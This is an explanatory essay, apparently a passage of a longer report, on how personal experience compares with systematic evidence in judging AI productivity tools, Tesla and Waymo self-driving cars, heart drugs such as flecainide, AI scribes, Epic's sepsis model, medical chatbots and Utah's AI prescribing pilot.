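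Michels and colleagues report a much larger gap, of roughly 70 percentage points, between the highest self-reported gains and the lowest independent measurements. The gap is this large mostly because the two figures come from different people doing different work. Anthropic employees estimated that AI had raised their productivity by 50%, while AI slowed METR's 16 developers down by 19%. The 39-point gap within METR's first trial is a fairer estimate of how far users misjudge their own gains. Independent measurements can also be favourable. In a field experiment with 4,867 developers at three organisations, which Michels and colleagues rate highly, those with an AI assistant completed about 26% more tasks per week.

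Users can also underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes a trial in which freelance programmers built a simple web server with or without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Those with Copilot finished 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%. So METR's 2025 trial doesn't justify subtracting 39 points from every user's estimate. The Copilot users were building something small and self-contained from scratch, while METR's developers were changing old code that they knew well. Both groups misjudged the effect by a wide margin, and they couldn't have known from their own experience whether their estimates were too high or too low.

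The most worrying result in Lobentanzer's review comes from a study of 252 physicians using an AI scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts the notes. Of these physicians, 86.5% believed that they were spending less time on notes. This belief had some support at the group level, since heavier use of the scribe went with modestly shorter writing times. But the researchers found no overall association between how much time individual physicians thought they had saved and how much their time had actually changed. A physician's report that the scribe saved time is therefore little evidence that it did so for that physician, with a likelihood ratio of about 1. A hospital that could afford the scribe for only half its doctors would gain little by asking who found it helpful. It would do better to choose the doctors who had been slowest at writing notes, because they saved the most time.

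## How has personal experience fared as a guide to self-driving cars?

Self-driving cars are a good case for comparing personal experience with systematic evidence. Many owners have published their impressions, and US rules require companies to report crashes to a federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). But people often judge one kind of self-driving system by their experience of another.

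Engineers class Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) as Level 2 automation because an owner has to supervise it. A driverless taxi is Level 4, which means it has to do all the driving in its service area and get itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European regulators, points out that the level describes who is responsible, not how well the software drives. On a single trip, a Level 2 car might drive as well as a Level 4 one.

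An owner who never takes over on a trip has learned little about whether the car could manage without her, because she was there to catch its mistakes, she chose the road and the weather, and the car may never have got stuck. Getting stuck has been a problem for Tesla's taxis. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, from the newsletter Motorhead (2026), counted five reported crashes in which an employee was driving the taxi by remote control. In four of them, the car had already stopped or couldn't continue by itself. Motorhead is strongly critical of Tesla, but these details come from Tesla's own reports to NHTSA.

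### RAND's 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, estimates how much driving it would take to demonstrate that driverless cars are safe. It starts from the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without killing anyone to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

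The table applies the same rule to less serious outcomes, using the human rates that Kalra and Paddock give.

| Outcome | US rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for one owner at 10,000 miles a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 27,500 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 390 years |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 160 years |

Less serious crashes are more common, so they take less driving to measure. A modest fleet can drive far enough to measure the most common kind, but no single owner ever will.

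These distances are minimums, because a real fleet will have some failures. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate like that of human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, to estimate that rate to within 20%. Their hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far, and longer if they were safer than human drivers.

Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles wouldn't allow statistical conclusions about safety. That is right for deaths, since average US drivers cause only about 0.1 deaths in that distance, but too sweeping for injuries. Average drivers would have about eight reported injuries over the same distance, so a fleet with one or none would very probably be safer.

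### Drives without an intervention

Electrek's *Tesla self-driving videos don’t do anything, give us the data* reports that when people ask for proof of progress, Musk often points them to videos of Teslas driving themselves or suggests that they try Full Self-Driving (FSD). Fred Lambert, who wrote the article and paid for FSD himself, accepts that it can drive for a few hundred miles without help, and says that even Tesla's most prominent critics don't deny this. He thinks the videos prove only this, and that the open question is how often FSD fails over millions of miles.

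Tesla had not published that figure, so Lambert relied on the FSD Community Tracker, a website where owners log each takeover. A "critical" takeover is one that the owner thinks prevented a serious incident. In mid-2025 the tracker had 40,000 miles of data on FSD version 13.2.9, with a critical takeover every 342 miles. By mid-2026 it had 344,000 miles on version 14, with one every 1,996 miles, according to a comment under DSHR's Blog's *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (2026). Ashok Elluswamy, who leads FSD's development, has said that unsupervised driving would require about 700,000 miles between critical takeovers, to match the average distance between human drivers' collisions.

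These figures help readers interpret a long drive without an intervention. Suppose an owner crosses the United States, about 2,800 miles, without a critical takeover.

| Average miles between critical takeovers | Chance of 2,800 miles without one |
|---|---|
| 342 (version 13.2.9) | 0.03% |
| 1,996 (version 14) | 25% |
| 700,000 (Elluswamy's target) | 99.6% |

Such a trip is about 900 times as likely with version 14's average as with version 13.2.9's, so it is very strong evidence that FSD has improved. But it is only four times as likely with a car that meets the target as with version 14. Even that small advantage disappears if many owners try and readers hear only about a success. If 20 owners attempt the crossing in version 14 cars, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%, about the same as if the cars met the target. With version 13.2.9, it would still be under 1%. (A cross-country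 route is mostly highway, where FSD needs less help, so the real chances for both versions are probably higher.)

Owners who said that FSD had got much better were therefore probably right. Someone who drives 1,000 miles a month would have had about three critical takeovers a month with version 13.2.9 and one every two months with version 14, a big enough change to notice in a season of ordinary driving. Smaller changes are harder to notice. Lambert found that earlier 13.2 versions had averaged over 500 miles between critical takeovers, so 13.2.9 was a step backwards, but the same driver would have had three takeovers a month instead of two, a difference that only the pooled records could show reliably.

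Musk was also right about the direction of change in January 2025, when he praised tracker data showing 724 highway miles between critical interventions, up from 85 with the previous major version. "This is what exponential improvement looks like," he wrote. Hetzner (2025) explained in *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing* that the data didn't show exponential improvement, because the older figure included builds from before Tesla redesigned its highway software. Without those builds, the improvement looked much more linear. In cities, the distance had risen only from 21 miles to 40. Many owners also couldn't run the new version because their cars had an older computer.

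The tracker also has problems, because its data come from volunteers who compete for weekly recognition and decide for themselves which takeovers were critical. Sceptics have also misused it. Will Lockett, a writer quoted in the DSHR's Blog comment, compared the tracker's 1,996 miles between takeovers with the 375,000 miles that he says an average American drives between crashes, and concluded that FSD "crashes" 187 times as often as people do. But many of those takeovers may not have prevented a crash. Elluswamy's target also compares interventions with collisions, but it is a cautious standard to meet before removing the driver, not an estimate of how often the car would crash.

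Tesla's critics have personal experience too. Reuters interviewed nine former Tesla employees who had labelled video from the cars, and seven said they wouldn't ride in a Tesla that was driving itself. The labellers saw many failures that owners never would, including near misses with children, so they are good witnesses to the kinds of mistakes FSD can make. But Tesla owners have driven over 6.5 billion miles with FSD. Even if serious failures were very rare, labellers would see many of them over that distance.

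### Musk's forecasts and the Austin taxis

Elon Musk has seen more of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software than almost anyone, although Tesla reportedly gave priority to the routes he drives. Most of the dates he predicted for when it would be ready have been far too early.

| Date | Musk's forecast | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | A million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla's first robotaxi rides began in June 2025 |
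| January 2025 | Unsupervised FSD in Texas that year | Tesla began removing safety monitors from its taxis on 22 January 2026, and owners still had to supervise FSD that June |
| May 2025 | 10,000 robotaxis possible, in theory, on the first day | The service started with 10 to 12 cars |
| July 2025 | Autonomous rides for about half the US population by the end of the year | Almost a year later, Tesla had 59 taxis in three Texas cities |

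The New York Times examined 602 goals that Musk announced for his companies over 15 years. According to an excerpt on DSHR's Blog, he achieved about 19% of them as promised and missed or was late on about 35%, while the outcome of another third was unclear. Musk had internal data and unreleased versions to go on as well as personal experience, but they didn't make him a good judge of timing. He also had a reason to keep investors hopeful, so personal experience can't be the only cause of his errors.

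Tesla's Austin service launched with an employee in each car as a safety monitor. Bloomberg later described "glowing early reviews" from the service's first riders, whom Tesla had picked. *'Elon is gambling'* (Hetzner, 2025) describes a ride by Joe Tegtmeyer, an enthusiast who posts about Tesla on X. Tegtmeyer called the 42-minute trip "almost perfect", apart from one moment at a railway crossing when the safety monitor had to stop the car because it hadn't noticed an approaching train. He said the software still needed some polish, and argued for putting more cars on the road.

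He honestly reported the failure, but the summary doesn't follow from his report. A car that needs help once in 42 minutes to avoid a train is not ready to drive without a monitor, even if the rest of the drive was smooth.

Elias Martinez, who runs the tracker, was more accurate that month. He is also a heavy user who has tested FSD since its early days. He said it had "come a long way" and worked most of the time. But he also had thousands of miles of other drivers' records, which showed a critical takeover roughly every 340 miles. He concluded that Tesla couldn't safely remove the monitors, and Tesla kept them for another six months.

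That verdict was about the cars of July 2025, and sceptics who treated it as permanent have done less well. *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* appeared on 24 February 2026, a month after Tesla began removing its monitors. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported that by August the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without monitors. In September Tesla began offering public rides in the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals.

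On 2 December 2026 Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles, but it didn't say whether this included miles with a human supervisor (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). The Cybercab was operating in Austin and Dallas, with Miami due to follow on 10 December. A crowdsourced tracker put the whole fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles, mostly in Texas and Florida. A fleet count can overstate the amount of service, though. In late September only eight vehicles had been active in Austin over the previous week (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles*). In late November Tesla still couldn't sell driverless rides in California, although Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, could.

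Tesla now runs a driverless taxi service, years later and much smaller than Musk predicted. Judging how safe it is requires the crash reports.

### What Tesla's crash reports show

By February 2026 Tesla had reported 14 crashes in Austin over roughly 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) repeated Electrek's estimate that this was nearly four times the rate of human drivers. At the time nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA could tell what happened in those crashes, because Tesla had redacted every description as confidential business information.

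Tesla later published descriptions of all 17 crashes up to March 2026, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* lists them. In eight, another road user ran into the Tesla, usually while it was standing still. In five, the software drove the car into something, such as a metal chain or a wooden pole. Remote operators caused two more, by steering into a fence in one and a construction barricade in the other. The remaining two involved a dog and a punctured tyre. Lambert, who had criticised Tesla's secrecy, acknowledged that many of the crashes were not its fault.

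The descriptions weaken the "four times" estimate, mostly because some of the crashes were so minor. Drivers don't report bumping a kerb at 2 miles per hour while parking, so the comparison counts such incidents for Tesla but not for human drivers. Removing the crashes that other drivers caused would introduce a different error, because human crash rates include those too. Monitors were also present in all 17 cases and may have prevented other crashes.

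People can draw opposite conclusions from the same federal data when the numbers are small. *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) reported that both incidents between mid-June and mid-July involved human drivers hitting a stationary Tesla. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reported Tesla's 22 July announcement that its taxis had driven that distance without supervision. Readers can't check which incidents the word "notable" leaves out. Even if the fleet had driven all 380,000 miles in the month Alvarez covered, the absence of crashes caused by Tesla would, by the rule of three, exclude only rates worse than one such crash per 127,000 miles.

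Motorhead drew the opposite conclusion in November, under a headline calling Tesla's taxis less safe than humans. Driverless crashes had risen from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. But the fleet's total driverless mileage was also growing very fast, from 380,000 miles in late July to nearly 2 million by the end of September. There were nine crashes in about the first 400,000 miles, or one every 44,000, and 15 in the next 1.6 million, or one every 107,000. On these figures, the crash rate per mile fell by more than half even as monthly crashes rose. With only 24 crashes, chance could explain part of the fall, and Tesla may have changed where and when it operated.

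The severity labels can make a crash seem more or less serious than it was. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a September report from Dallas that the federal data list as a crash with a fixed object and a hospital visit. The car had driven over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour, and a passenger later said they had sought medical care. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) covers the first eight Cybercab crashes, which included contact with an SUV at 0.4 miles per hour and a collision at 53 miles per hour whose injuries Tesla listed as "unknown". Four of the eight cars had human supervisors.

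### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

FSD has been used for far more miles than the taxis have, but its safety figures measure the software and the driver together. Tesla said that in early 2025 its cars drove 7.44 million miles per accident with driver assistance on, compared with about 700,000 for the average American driver. Its executives have since told investors that FSD is "10x safer" than human driving.

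In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal criticised these comparisons in a letter to NHTSA that drew on a Reuters investigation (Senator Markey's office, 2026). According to the letter, Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with the much broader group of US crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. It also compared its cars with an American fleet that is much older and has fewer safety features. Tesla counted a crash as involving FSD only if the system was on within the last five seconds, whereas NHTSA uses 30. If FSD steers towards a barrier and the driver grabs the wheel six seconds before the impact, Tesla's figures leave the crash out. Tesla may also never receive data from a crash that destroys the car's communications equipment.

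*Article 39* makes a better comparison, between Teslas using FSD and Teslas that people drove manually with safety features such as automatic braking. FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road. This is a large advantage, but it is at most a threefold reduction rather than a tenfold one.

Tesla also acknowledges that this comparison separates types of road but doesn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, all of which could influence when drivers use FSD. For example, if owners turn FSD off in heavy rain, the crashes that rain causes will count against manual driving. Tesla describes its results as observational associations, not as causal estimates from a randomised experiment. It also credits part of the safety record to drivers' ability to take over, which is reasonable for a supervised product but means the figures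 can't show what would happen without the driver.

The European tests in the same dashboard were more controlled but covered far fewer miles. Tesla's engineering drivers covered 793,000 miles in eight countries without a collision "due to" FSD's performance. Over that distance, average US drivers would have about 1.5 reported crashes from any cause and a 22% chance of having none. On fixed routes through six cities, FSD passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests and failed about 77. Tesla recorded no safety-critical events among them, but trained drivers were supervising.

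Critics' raw counts of supervised crashes need the same care. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reported 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) later identified three more fatal crashes from redacted federal records. Average US drivers cause about four deaths every 367 million miles. FSD alone covered nearly 2 billion miles in 2025, or over 160 million a month, and its use may have grown since. The federal count also includes crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system. July's four fatal crashes could therefore be better or worse than average, and NHTSA can't determine which because it doesn't require companies to report how many miles their cars drive.

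### Waymo's record

Waymo has the largest record of driving with nobody at the wheel. Victor, Kusano and colleagues examined its first million such miles in *Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system*. They found no reported injuries, and only two collisions serious enough to match those in a national database of crashes that involved both a police report and a tow truck. The lack of injuries was weak evidence of safety, because average US drivers would have had fewer than one injury over the same distance.

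Later studies covered enough miles to compare crash rates. Waymo's researchers divided the number of crashes it had reported to NHTSA by its driverless miles and calculated a similar rate for human drivers. They then adjusted for the type of vehicle and road, and for crashes that people never report. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes the results. Over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's rate was 80% lower than the human rate for crashes with a reported injury and 55% lower for crashes reported to the police. A 2025 study extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash, and found the biggest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

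RAND's report gives a human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or about 382 with an estimate of unreported ones included. Correcting for unreported crashes can therefore make the same robotaxi look twice as good compared with human drivers.

Insurance claims avoid much of this difficulty because the other party decides whether to file one. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles in four cities. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. Against drivers of the newest cars, the comparison Tesla's critics ask for, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

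*Where ADS Crashes Differ* provides a partial check that needs no mileage figures from the companies, because it looks only at the share of crashes of each type. Its results fit Waymo's finding that intersection collisions and single-vehicle crashes fell the most, but this method can't show whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

The evidence still calls for caution, because Waymo's own staff helped produce much of it and it comes from a handful of cities, so it may not hold in places with heavy snow. Crash rates also don't measure other kinds of failure. The senators' letter cites a report by officials that five Waymos blocked emergency crews during a shooting. It also cites a January 2026 Bloomberg article by David Zipper, whose headline was that we still don't know whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers.

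Zipper had a point about deaths. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026. Average US drivers would cause about two deaths over that distance. At that pace, Waymo would have passed RAND's 275 million miles during the summer, but that threshold applies only to a fleet with no deaths. A single death would raise it to about 435 million. The evidence that Waymo does better than human drivers on injuries and insurance claims is already strong.

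Waymo's passengers can't add much to those numbers, but they know things the numbers don't measure. Jessie Wolinsky, who is legally blind, told California regulators in 2023 that riding in a Waymo gave her "a feeling of safety that I've never had before", because she could travel alone without fearing harassment or assault by a driver. Her rides couldn't establish how often the cars crash, but her account is better evidence than any crash study of how much traveling without a driver mattered to her.

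## How has clinical experience fared as a guide to treatments and medical AI?

Doctors learned long ago how little one person's experience can show. For most of medicine's history, they judged a treatment by whether their own patients got better after it. But most people with a cold, a sore back or a rash get better anyway. Many also see a doctor when their symptoms are at their worst, so they would probably improve over the next week whatever the doctor did.

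Suppose 90 in 100 patients with some infection recover within a week without treatment, and a new drug raises that to 95. A doctor gives the drug to ten patients and all ten recover. The likelihood ratio in favour of the drug is (0.95 ÷ 0.90)¹⁰, or about 1.7, so the ten recoveries are only weak evidence that it works. The doctor remembers them accurately, but she never saw how the same patients would have done without the drug. A randomised trial provides a comparison by giving similar patients a placebo.

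Harm can be even harder to see, because sick patients sometimes die whatever their doctors do. If a drug kills a few more of them, the extra deaths in any one practice may look like bad luck.

### The drugs that stopped the extra heartbeats

The best-known example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. People who have survived a heart attack often have extra heartbeats from the heart's lower chambers, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. By the early 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. *Effect of Flecainide in Idiopathic Premature Ventricular Contractions and the Induced Cardiomyopathy* describes a 1983 study of 35 patients in which a single injection of one such drug, flecainide, eliminated every extra beat in every patient for one to 24 hours. This suggested that the drugs would also prevent sudden deaths.

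A doctor who prescribed flecainide had the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein ask for, since she could watch the extra heartbeats disappear from the monitor. But she couldn't tell from it whether the drug had made the patient more likely to be alive in a year.

According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, safety data from the first half of the 1980s linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with existing heart disease. US regulators approved the drug in 1985 for a more dangerous abnormal rhythm, and CAST began in 1987 to test whether suppressing the extra beats saved lives.

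According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the researchers enrolled 1,498 people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. They randomly assigned 755 to flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, and 743 to a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting. After an average of ten months, 63 of the patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of those on the placebo (3.5%). The researchers estimated that the drugs multiplied the risk of death by 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and they stopped this part of the trial early. They continued testing a third drug, which also suppressed the extra beats, but stopped in 1992 because more patients were dying on it.

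The drugs killed about one extra patient in 20, a very large effect, but a doctor would have had trouble noticing it in her own practice. If she had 20 such patients, she would expect 1.7 deaths over ten months if they all took the drugs and 0.7 if none did. The chance of exactly one death is 32% with the drugs and 36% without, so a doctor who lost one patient would have learned almost nothing about whether the drugs were harmful. Even if all 20 took the drugs, there was about a one in six chance that none would die. When the drug did kill someone, the patient died suddenly of an abnormal heart rhythm, which is what she had prescribed it to prevent, so she might well have concluded that she should have started treatment sooner.

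Doctors then applied the result to patients the trial hadn't studied. Guidelines came to warn against flecainide for many other kinds of heart disease, such as a thickened or weakened heart muscle. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* calls this a major error of interpretation, because there was no direct evidence of harm in those groups. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* adds that CAST's patients were unlike today's. Only 19% had had a procedure to open a blocked artery, and another 19% had had bypass surgery.

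The evidence in the other direction is not strong either. One review of the records of 348 patients found no increase in deaths on flecainide, but their doctors chose who got the drug and may have picked healthier patients. Guideline writers who had just seen a promising treatment kill people had good reason to be cautious. But a trial of patients with recent heart attacks is weak evidence about everyone with heart disease.

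### A case where experience was enough

Defibrillation, another heart treatment, needed no placebo group. In ventricular fibrillation the heart quivers instead of pumping, and the patient dies within minutes unless someone restores the rhythm. In 1947 the American surgeon Claude Beck was operating on a 14-year-old boy when the boy's heart began to fibrillate. Beck applied electric shocks directly to the heart, it began to beat normally, and the boy survived.

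To use invented numbers, suppose one patient in 1,000 would recover from this without help and shocks would save one in three. A single rescue then has a likelihood ratio of over 300. Someone who had given the idea a 5% chance of working should have raised that to about 95% after hearing about the boy.

The surgeon saw the outcome that mattered, in a patient who would otherwise almost certainly have died. Speed doesn't explain the difference, because flecainide also acted quickly and visibly. It is much harder to judge whether to implant a defibrillator in someone who might never need one, and cardiologists turned to randomised trials to find out.

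Some reports about medical AI resemble Beck's, such as when a chatbot diagnoses a rare disease and a definitive test then confirms it. Most claims about medical AI are more like the claim that flecainide saved lives, because they concern an average effect on patients, most of whom would have done all right without the AI.

### How doctors feel about AI scribes, and what the logs show

Doctors who use AI scribes to draft their notes tend to like them. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six health systems. After 30 days with a scribe, the share with burnout had fallen from 51.9% to 38.8%. But the study had no comparison group, and people who agree to try a scribe in a particularly bad month may feel better the next month anyway.

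Randomised trials address that problem. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 review, covers 13 studies of AI scribes and treats two randomised trials as the best evidence. In one of them, Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties to one of two scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of working. Physicians rated how demanding their work was on a scale from 0 to 400. Ratings fell by 39.9 points with DAX Copilot and 31.7 with Nabla.

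The researchers also used software logs to measure how long the physicians spent writing notes. Nabla's users spent 9.5% less time than the control group. DAX Copilot's users spent only 1.7% less, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, even though DAX Copilot seemed to ease the work most. The gap between the two scribes' ratings could easily be due to chance, however. The physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their appointments, so the effect on writing time may be larger when someone uses a scribe every time.

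Pooling more studies doesn't settle whether AI scribes save time. The review's combined estimate is a modest saving, but the interval around it runs from a large saving to a substantial increase. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* suggests one way doctors could get the wrong impression. In simulated appointments, documentation took 36.3% of the time without a scribe and 11.2% with one, but the appointments as a whole were not significantly shorter.

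The doctors may still be right to like scribes. They are the best judges of how tired they feel, and looking at a patient instead of a keyboard may leave them less exhausted even if they go home no earlier. Some of the improvement could come from expecting a scribe to help, since the doctors knew whether they had one. A hospital that wants less burnout should still take their reports seriously, but if it wants to fit in more appointments, it should check the logs, especially since individual doctors' beliefs about the time they had saved were unrelated to the time they actually saved in the study of 252 physicians described earlier.

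### Epic's sepsis alarm

A doctor can at least read and correct an AI scribe's notes, but an alarm shows her only its warnings, not the patients it has missed.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic, a company that makes electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 38,455 hospital stays. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1. Epic's model got 0.63, well below the 0.76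 to 0.83 in the company's fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

Epic disputed the study. One of the researchers conceded in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the company's analysis wasn't wrong, but said the company had defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise and don't match what doctors care about. The Michigan team also left out scores from after a clinician had stepped in. This matters because the model used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics, the order could raise the patient's score and set off an alarm. She might then reasonably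 think the model was good, although the alarm gave her no new information.

Hospitals could also have had genuinely different experiences with the model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version gave results from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83. A hospital near the top of that range had good reason to praise the model, but its praise was a poor guide to how well the model would work at another hospital.

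All of this concerns a model that Epic has since replaced. In 2022 it released a second version, which uses a different statistical method and which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version in the same systems. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what outsiders found.

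The new version still raises many false alarms. When Wong and colleagues set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 of every 100 patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 for the old version. Its correct alarms typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The researchers had to exclude the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases in which patients met the criteria within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. They measured how well the model predicts sepsis, not whether fewer patients die.

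Someone who cites the 0.63 today to judge Epic's model is mostly describing its first version, from 2018. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the second version, but more than 100 still had the first.

### Chatbots alone and chatbots with patients

Patients now often tell stories of diagnosing themselves with a chatbot. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for people in general in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised experiment with 1,298 UK adults. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home, with conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Each participant read up to two, named the conditions that might be responsible, and chose what to do on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance.

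The researchers randomly assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, which did very well at naming conditions. The table shows how much of that success carried over to the participants.

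| Stage | How often it included a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| Model's messages to a participant | 65.7% to 73.2%, depending on the model |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The models alone chose the right next step 56.3% of the time, while participants chose it about 43% of the time with or without a chatbot.

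Some of the loss happened because people left out relevant information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message was incomplete. More was lost because models that mentioned the right condition usually mentioned wrong ones too. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

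When a doctor tries a chatbot on a few of her own cases, her test is much closer to the first row of the table than the last. She knows which symptoms matter, types them all in, and recognises the right answer among three suggestions. Her expertise makes her a better judge of each answer, but it also makes her less representative of the patients who will be asking the questions. She could be right that the chatbot is excellent and still have little idea how it would do with them.

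Formal tests without real users were no better a guide. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical licensing exam questions matched to a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using them answered that scenario correctly. Researchers also often test chatbots with simulated patients played by another language model. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did well on different scenarios than real people did.

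The experiment has limits. Participants were paid £2.25 to consider an imaginary illness, and someone with a real and frightening headache might describe it more carefully, or less. The data were collected from August to October 2024, so the models were already old when the paper came out in February 2026 and are well out of date now. A newer chatbot that asks good follow-up questions could recover much of what people leave out. The 34.5% figure is therefore weak evidence about today's chatbots. But the study does show that a model can have nearly all the medical knowledge a task requires and still give its users no benefit, which nobody could have learned without watching ordinary people use it.

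### Utah's first 600 acne patients

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot that lets AI write new prescriptions as well as renew existing ones. Nolla Health's app costs $4.99 a month. Adults with mild to moderate acne fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the AI picks from a fixed list of creams and other topical treatments. Utah's agreement with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), states that the state is relaxing its rules for the pilot without endorsing the product.

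The pilot reduces supervision as evidence comes in. For the first 100 patients, physicians approve every prescription before it goes out. For the next 500 or so, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician checks every case afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample. They do this weekly, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). In ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), the company instead describes checking a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the AI passes to a human.

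If physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 3%. If they find none in the next 500 either, those 500 alone put it below about 0.6%. This order is sensible because doctors can stop a bad prescription while they know least about how common errors are.

However, the company can move on without a perfect record if it reaches 95% agreement with physicians, has no serious adverse events and gets written approval from the state. Five disagreements in the first 100 would meet the agreement target, but the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 10%. Nolla says clinicians already agree with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations, so it should expect a few disagreements. Many may be harmless, since two dermatologists can prefer different creams.

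The target for serious harm is zero, but 500 patients are too few to reveal much about rare reactions. The table shows the chance of seeing no such reactions in the first stage, with 100 patients, and in the second, with 500.

| True rate of serious harm | Chance of none in 100 patients | Chance of none in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

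That is probably acceptable for acne cream, where serious harm is unlikely. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, also cites more than 10,000 cases that the company tested beforehand. Those could reveal much rarer mistakes, if someone checked each case properly and the cases resemble the patients who sign up.

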